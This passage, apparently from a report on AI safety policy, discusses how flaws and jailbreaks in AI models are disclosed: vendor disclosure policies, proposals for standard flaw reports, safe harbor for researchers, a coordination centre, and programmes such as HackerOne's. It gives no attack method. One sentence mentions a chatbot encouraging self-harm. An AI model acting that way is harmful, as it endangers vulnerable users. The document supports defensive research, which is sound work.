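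One flaw can also affect many models, as it can with software. Log4Shell affected a great many products, but they all contained the same faulty code, which vendors could find and replace with a corrected version. Models from different companies may share a weakness without sharing any code, so somebody has to try the attack on each model, and each company needs its own fix. Telling all the companies early also makes the attack more likely to leak.

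*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that vendors and researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, although most real incidents involved harmful content. Only 16 percent of vendors specified which AI problems they would accept reports about. Another 44 percent didn't mention AI in their policies, and 39 percent either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Someone who found that a chatbot encouraged self-harm might therefore have had nowhere to report it.

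### Standard reports and legal protection

Researchers who test a model without permission also risk losing access to it. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

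Longpre and colleagues addressed both problems in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard flaw report, modelled on those in software security, so that companies could reproduce flaws and decide which to handle first. They also asked companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, and proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' work on them.

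The centre would help most with flaws that affect several companies, because a finder could report once instead of writing to each developer. It would also hold many working attacks, which would make it an obvious target for theft. The centre would have to keep some details private, at least at first, for the same reasons developers do, although the summary describes it as public.

Parts of these proposals now exist. HackerOne (2026) launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action, relax some terms of service and support researchers whom third parties sue over authorised work. In the summer, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for outsiders to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme gives outsiders a clear route to report one kind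 of flaw in one model, which is much narrower than what Longpre and colleagues wanted.

Researchers have also built FLARE-AI, a tool for standard reports, with help from 49 experts at 32 organisations. It is meant to send a single report to every company concerned. But when it was presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

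Legal protection is similarly limited. HackerOne's safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and it is unclear how many frontier developers have adopted it. A researcher testing a jailbreak on five companies' models would need protection from all five.
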